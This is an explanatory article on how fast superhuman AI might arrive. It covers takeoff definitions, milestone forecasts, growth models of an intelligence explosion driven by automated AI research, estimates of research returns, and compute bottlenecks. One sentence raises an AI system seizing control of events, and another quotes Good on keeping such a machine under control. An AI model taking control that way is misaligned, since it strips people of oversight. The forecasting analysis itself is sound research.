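# Fast or gradual: how superhuman AI might arrive, and the probabilities experts give

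## What counts as a fast or a gradual transition to superhuman AI?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that far surpasses the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. No existing system does this, but many researchers expect that one eventually will. They disagree about how AI will go from matching human experts to far surpassing them. The period between these two points is usually called the takeoff, or the transition.

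Some expect a fast transition to superhuman AI that happens mostly inside a laboratory. In this scenario, AI systems take over the job of improving AI. They propose changes, run experiments and train a successor that does the same job better, and within months the company has systems that would otherwise have taken many years to build. Others expect a gradual transition, in which AI keeps improving roughly as it has so far. People still choose the experiments and check the results, and getting from expert level to far beyond it takes long enough for laws, firms and schools to change along the way. Forecasters can give a probability for each scenario.

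The fast transition is called an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years' worth of advances arrive in months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They take the prospect seriously partly because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier.

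The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument much earlier, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage that people still repeat. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

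Good's premises imply only that each machine can improve on the last, which is weaker than his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They don't specify how long a round of improvement takes or how large the improvement is. A machine that needed ten years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy all of them. Most of the later dispute is about those two quantities, which have been hard to debate because people measure speed in different ways.

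### Clocks and economies

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the transition, or takeoff, by how long it takes to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves takeoffs lasting weeks unclassified. Based on a simple growth equation, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

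Measuring the transition in clock time is useful because it shows how long people would have to respond. A government could pass a law during a two-year transition but couldn't even convene a meeting during a ten-minute one. However, it is hard to decide when the transition starts and ends, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. With abilities this uneven, AI may reach "human level" on different tasks over several years, so two observers could choose quite different start dates.

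Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued against the idea of a sudden breakthrough within a small group, and he wanted a claim that events could eventually prove wrong. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every path would count as slow, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling also contain a doubling.

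If world output rises from 100 to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years and then doubles to 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's standard. If it rises only from 100 to 113 over the same four years and then doubles to 226 in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. Even the slow path requires growth of about 19% a year for four years, compared with the roughly 3% that is normal now, at which output takes more than two decades to double.

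The two scales can therefore disagree about the same events, so a forecast of a "fast takeoff" means little unless the forecaster gives a unit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known fast scenario, is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. The story goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within the year 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). That is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's bands and an intelligence explosion by the definition in Chan and colleagues. On Christiano's test, it would count as fast if world output then doubled within a year, because nothing close to 19% annual growth came before it.

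### Arrival, capability and effects

People often confuse three questions: when AI will match human experts, how quickly its abilities will grow after that, and how quickly those abilities will change the economy and the physical world. People in the field call answers to the first question "timelines". The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* calls the speed in the second question "capabilities takeoff speed" and the speed in the third "impact takeoff speed".

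AI capability and its economic impact can change at different speeds. A laboratory might build generally superhuman AI while the economy barely changes. Chan and colleagues allow for this because scientific experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time, and AI would still be subject to regulation. The economy can also change suddenly while AI improves fairly steadily. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. In a made-up example, people produce 100 units a year, while AI output starts at 2 units and grows tenfold every year. Total output goes from 102 to 120 to 300. Although AI output grows at a constant rate, the economy more than doubles in one year with almost no warning, which would count as fast under Christiano's test.

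World output is a flawed measure of AI progress because it reflects AI only once AI is a large share of the economy. It would also be no use if an AI system seized control of events before making anyone much richer. But it is still a sensible measure of how fast society will feel the change.

Survey results show how much the choice of question matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and that labour would be fully automated by 2116, which requires deployment as well as ability. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years, so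 wording explains some of the 69-year gap, but probably not most of it.

The date when human-level AI arrives is also separate from how fast it improves afterwards. A forecaster can expect human-level AI within a few years and then a long climb to superhuman AI, or expect it only after decades and then an intelligence explosion. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for preferring early arrival and gradual improvement (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at about human level across all kinds of tasks). Good also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that has no bearing on what such a machine would do once somebody built it.

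### Two meanings of "gradual"

People who call themselves gradualists do not all expect the same future, and the difference is bigger than the shared label suggests.

Some gradualists expect a great deal of growth, but without jumps. Christiano's 2018 position was that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that this version will already transform the world, so the big changes begin earlier and come in steps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as the heir to the economist Robin Hanson on the gradualist side of the debate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the same blog, compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, with every point only a little higher than its neighbour, but which you still would not want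 to ski down. The essay is about the researcher Tom Davidson, who modelled the step from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. "Slow" seems a poor word for this, and the essay expresses regret for having used it.

Others expect gradual progress because they think something will hold it back. *Superintelligence 6* reports that the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, since the work soon has to wait on slower processes. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow progress: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. Someone who gives these frictions enough weight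 can accept that AI will do nearly all AI research and still deny that years of progress will happen in months.

The two groups should expect different early signs. If growth is smooth and steep, the pace of AI progress should rise noticeably well before superhuman AI exists, and keep rising. If bottlenecks dominate, the share of research done by AI could grow from a quarter to nine tenths while the pace hardly changes. Evidence of acceleration therefore counts heavily against the bottleneck view but hardly at all against Christiano's view that growth will be smooth and steep. Such evidence can also lead people to expect much faster progress while they still believe the transition will be continuous. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon.

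### Milestones, medians and most likely years

Because "human level" is so vague, forecasters have tried to define narrower milestones. The most widely used set comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
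| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

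The wording for the Automated Coder comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The wording for the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The definition of superintelligence goes back to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Defining a milestone by what a company would give up replaces an argument about the nature of intelligence with a choice that managers could actually face. The bar is lower than it may sound, because a firm might prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI and still do better with both. In the stricter 2025 version, an Automated Coder replaced a project's entire coding staff and a Superhuman AI Researcher made all human researchers obsolete, so dates from the two years don't refer to quite the same event.

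How fast a transition seems also depends on where it starts. Getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes much more progress than getting there from TED-AI, so a one-year transition implies much faster progress if it starts from the Automated Coder.

The probabilities that forecasters give for these milestones are subjective. They express degrees of belief, because there are no past cases to count. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance thinks, roughly, that $30 would be a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Many of these probabilities are also conditional. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher assuming that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development, so their figure doesn't account for the possibility that governments might step in.

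A forecast of when a milestone will arrive spreads probability over many years, and there is more than one way to summarize it as a single year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030, when the total rises from 45% to 55%.

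The title of *AI 2027* caused this misunderstanding. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's web page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

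## How could AI research done by AI set off an intelligence explosion?

One older argument for a fast transition doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and made of much the same cells. Yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. Yudkowsky reasons that if a fairly small change to a brain can have that effect, a fairly small change to an AI system might too, and a laboratory could go from unimpressive AI to superhuman AI with little warning.

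Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from nuclear weapons. Adding uranium to a pile does very little until there is enough to sustain a chain reaction, and then one bomb can destroy a city. AI Impacts found that the first atomic bombs' gain in energy per kilogram over earlier explosives equalled thousands of years of progress at the previous rate, but it found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Yudkowsky has also cited Go, where programs went from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, after engineers improved and simplified the design.

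Christiano replies that weaker versions normally come first. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for engineering ability, so it is not very surprising that engineering appeared late and then developed quickly. AI companies, however, constantly try to make their systems useful, and they will sell a mediocre version for whatever it can do. Few organisations were competing to build a strong Go program. In a crowded industry, rivals pick up small gains as they appear, which leaves less room for a big one.

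Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady, which fits Christiano's account better. But his reply doesn't address another part of the nuclear comparison, which is that a chain reaction has a threshold. The reaction grows if each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average, and dies out if it sets off fewer. A nuclear pile can approach that threshold smoothly and still behave very differently once past it. Much of the current debate is about whether AI research has a similar threshold.

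### The loop, step by step

Chan and colleagues split the loop behind an intelligence explosion into two steps. First, AI systems get better and faster at research, which in effect gives the laboratory more researchers. Then this larger workforce builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

The first step could be a very large increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, each doing a day's work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, or 2 million to 200 million researchers, while leading AI companies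 employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's models, and nobody knows whether the second assumption will hold.

Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse to see why the extra labour might matter. If today's laboratories had a tenth of their researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically. The comparison is fair, but losing nine in ten researchers may slow progress more than adding nine times as many would speed it up, since people usually try the most promising ideas first.

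The second step makes this a loop. When researchers find a way to run an equally good model on a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many automated researchers. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and a substantial part of that fall came from software rather than cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues calculate that at this pace, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

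Many technologies contribute to their own development. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the work, so better tools sped up only part of the process. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one. A company can also put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction that can take years.

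*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this reasoning to technology as a whole. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. This hardly matters at first, because the AI share is small. Once the two are of similar size, overall research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate, and the paper estimates that a century's worth of technological progress could then take less than ten years.

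The loop reaches full strength only when AI can carry out whole research projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues note that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. They call this extrapolation tentative, but they think the possibility of even full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously.

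### When progress speeds up and when it fades

A huge workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because research gets harder. The usual way to weigh the two effects is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of compute, and let L be the effective number of researchers. The rate at which A improves is

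dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because many of them get in each other's way or have the same idea. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

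Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. The number of researchers that C can support rises in proportion to efficiency, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = constant · A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement in the software makes the next percentage gain come sooner if λ is larger than β, and later if λ is smaller. The threshold, λ = β, plays the same role as the one in the chain reaction.

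Different papers use r for different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, and a given case falls on the same side of that threshold under either definition, but the values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 under the first definition and 1.2 under the second. From here on, r means λ/β.

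How fast things happen depends on the difference between the exponents, p = λ − β. Because the growth rate g is proportional to A^p, it changes at the rate dg/dt = p · g². The solution, with g0 as the starting growth rate, is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − p · g0 · t)

Suppose efficiency is growing sixfold a year when AI takes over the research, so g0 = ln 6, or 1.79 a year. Chan and colleagues use a similar estimate for recent software progress, a doubling every four and a half months. The table shows what happens for four values of p.

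| p = λ − β | Change in the pace of progress | Time taken | Total efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Rises tenfold | About 1.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 0.1 | Rises tenfold | About 5 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 0 | None | – | Sixfold every year |
| −0.2 | Halves | About 2.8 years | 32-fold |

The last column matters as much as the third. With p = 0.1, the loop is above the threshold and progress accelerates, but the pace reaches ten times its starting level only after the software has become ten billion times more efficient on the same chips. Software may well reach its physical limits before then. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because of these limits, and nobody knows how far away they are. With p = −0.2, progress slows, yet AI still becomes 32 times more efficient in under three years, far faster than almost any other technology improves.

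The example probably understates how abruptly progress would speed up at first, because it starts from the current pace. A company that suddenly gained millions of capable automated researchers might speed up at once, whatever the value of p, which determines only whether the pace then keeps rising.

### What the estimates of r rest on

The most cited estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They counted the papers published in a field to measure how fast research effort had grown, and compared this with how fast the field's software had become more efficient. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative research effort doubles once, r is 2. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The table compares two of these with estimates by Tom Davidson and Tom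 Houlden for computer vision and by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. Tadepalli (2026) compiled the comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Estimate by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
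| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's third area was reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Its range is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

The chess result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the lowest estimate, the only central estimate below the threshold, and the one based on the best data on output. Ho and Whitfill note that the chess data are much better because ratings record how strong programs were each year. For the other fields, they had only an average growth rate and had to assume steady progress. But chess programming is a small, specialised field and may be a poor guide to research at a large AI company.

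Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today. Their calculation uses the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three areas, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

The λ value of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, even though λ was meant to allow for wasted effort. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right even though the data cannot separate the two exponents. The ratio determines which side of the threshold AI research is on, but the timing depends on the difference between the exponents. Keeping the ratio and lowering λ to 0.5 lowers p from 0.39 to 0.14. In the worked example above, the pace would then take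 more than three and a half years to rise tenfold. The 17-month figure is therefore much less certain than the claim that r is above 1.

That claim has problems too, and correcting them would move r in different directions. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, a technique in modern language models that owes a great deal to computer vision. Research input has probably grown more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them, so including outside work would raise r. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which again suggests a higher figure. But they come from years when compute was growing very quickly, and some software advances help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones with little.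 If growing compute contributed to past software progress, r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that avoids counting papers, based on OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that its compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency grew at 1.1 (these are continuous rates, like the 1.79 above). They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, these numbers imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If research needs both labour and compute for experiments, and compute stays fixed, they conclude that all their estimates should be cut to a third, which puts every central figure below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise found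 that the answer depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute.

The model may not apply to an intelligence explosion, because economists have tested it on economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it also implies that a large enough team could make unlimited progress in five minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and shows that progress may then fail to keep accelerating even where r looks high enough.

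So the evidence suggests, but not conclusively, that r is above 1 when researchers' labour is the only input that counts. Chan and colleagues similarly find that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they say this finding rests on limited data and simplified models.

### Loops through chips and money

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for a loop that runs through software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider an AI system that can handle all of AI development, from choosing questions to testing the finished model, and conclude that its gains could outrun diminishing returns. Tadepalli reports that their estimates of r run from 1 to 4.

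Later work adds other loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes three: AI can improve software, design better chips, and help build more chip factories. It estimates the chance that each loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production. The loops that seem most likely to work are also the slowest, since factories take years to build. A person could reasonably expect all three together to accelerate progress and still doubt that software alone would compress years of progress into months.

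In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include these interactions in a model of the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, so better software can lead to better hardware, which in turn helps software research. Research also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a sector whose own returns are too low to sustain an explosion can still contribute to one.

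In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, plus only 5% automation in other sectors, was enough for output to head towards infinity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this result as long as automation spread quickly enough. Six years is much longer than the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated, but the simulation has a wider scope.

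### Faster than exponential, but not vertical

In the growth equation with p = 1/3, the pace rises tenfold in about a year and a half, and two months later the result is infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation might still describe a real process well until something stops the growth, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease.

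Ord shows that progress can be faster than exponential and still remain finite on every date. In exponential growth, the percentage gain each year stays the same, whereas in these cases it keeps rising forever. This would happen, for example, if each automated researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of colleagues it had. In the kind of equation used above, such cases fill only a narrow band between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite by a particular date.

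They become the normal case once the model accounts for the time each loop takes. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel between them before the system can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, too short for most listeners to notice. In AI development a step can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

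If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the steps become. Growth can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers do the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

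Even if the time each AI generation takes shrinks towards zero, growth may never reach a singularity. If generations take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, generation times shrink in this way and capability multiplies by an astronomically growing factor at each step, but there is no singularity. In the second, generation times shrink very slightly faster and each step adds less capability than the one before, yet there is a singularity as long as the total added has no upper limit. Whether growth reaches a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly generation times shrink, rather than on how much each step adds.

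Real generation times range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for training a new model, to decades for a new method of making chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero, because the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. In the worked example, efficiency is already doubling every two weeks at ten times the starting pace. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more, so most of the later gains would have to come from improvements that don't need a new run.

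In one path that Ord finds particularly plausible, the generation time shortens from human to machine timescales as AI takes over the work, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into an exponential much steeper than today's, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. Such an explosion could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

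These results also limit what anyone can learn by watching for an explosion. Ord shows that a measure of AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever, without reaching a singularity, though many people would take such growth as a sign that one was coming. Whether growth becomes vertical depends on the curve's entire future course, so a few months of measurements can provide evidence but cannot settle the question. The choice of measure also matters, because METR's task length could rise to infinity if an AI system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it remained worse than people at other things. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

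### More researchers or better ones

The A in these equations measures efficiency, so strictly speaking they describe growth in the number of researchers and include little about how clever those researchers are. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli worries that the equations could instead overstate the explosion, because a model that counts only the total amount of research labour implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and thinks the assumption hides a way for the loop to fail.

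His model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. An AI that starts writing better code with the same amount of compute counts as more efficient, and it gains capability only when it can do a task that previously needed a person.

An intelligence explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but the project still has to wait for people to finish theirs. Suppose AI did nine tenths of the tasks instantly, and extra work on one task could not make up at all for missing work on another. People could then concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research would go at most ten times faster. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how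 far such substitution is possible, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the chips can still run only the same number of automated researchers, so the company has to spread them more thinly.

Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each kind of progress, and each has to be above 1 for the loop to keep accelerating. For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. They give a rate of 0.92 a year, which means efficiency grows about two and a half times each year. Dividing this rate by the growth in research staff, 0.86 a year, gives a return of 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling required.

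Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and he attributed 46% of the growth to software. He then estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each time the length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

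To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before full automation. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

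The rate of efficiency progress is also where the sources disagree most. Tadepalli's two and a half times a year is far below the sixfold figure in the worked example. With the sixfold figure, his efficiency return would have been about 2.1 instead of 1.07. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since the higher one is about the compute needed to train a model, whereas Tadepalli is mainly interested in the compute needed to run one, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have. Better data on the compute needed to run models would help more than any other measurement in his model to show whether the loop can sustain itself.

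The model leaves out two possibilities that matter to people who expect a very fast transition. AI never fully automates research in the model, because humans always keep some tasks, although their share keeps shrinking. And if AI became better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at that one task. Superhuman research taste is one of the main drivers of the explosion in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

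## What could keep progress gradual?

In the equations for an intelligence explosion, AI research is mostly thinking, so more and better automated researchers bring faster progress. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and they have to wait for results. If these limit progress more than thinking does, a laboratory could automate all its researchers and hardly speed up.

### Compute for experiments

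AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Automated researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But with a fixed stock of chips, they couldn't run many more experiments, and running the automated researchers would itself use some of those chips.

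How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). The table shows how total research effort grows when a laboratory gets many more researchers but no more compute, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers | Upper limit |
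|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 32 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Effort can grow without limit if the inputs are substitutes, but if they are complements it levels off however many researchers there are. An elasticity of 0.9 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an enormous increase in research, whereas at 0.5 even a very large number of automated researchers would add little.

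Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2.58 will use about six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of 0 won't change the mix.

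One version of their model, which measures compute in raw calculations, gave a σ of 2.58. Another gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That version measures compute by the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

To see why the unit matters, suppose that calculations become ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many. A full-size experiment then costs ten times more. Over the same period, the company moves much of its budget from staff to compute. If we measure compute in calculations, the company has spent more on something that became cheaper, which suggests that compute can easily replace people. But a full-size experiment became more expensive, so measuring compute in experiments suggests that the company spent more because it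 couldn't manage without them.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, from four companies. They lacked direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute each year. This keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second version of the model is supposed to measure how companies vary that number. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which would make compute and labour complements. If raw calculations were the right unit, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

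The difference between the estimates matters a lot because, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier for a team of constant size. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion alone.

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some results already carry over from very small scales, and that more research could improve the methods for predicting large-scale results. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand experiments with the compute it now uses for one. A fixed advantage like this wouldn't change the long-run result. But if automated researchers kept getting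 better at predicting large-scale results, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips. There is little data on how quickly that skill might improve.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

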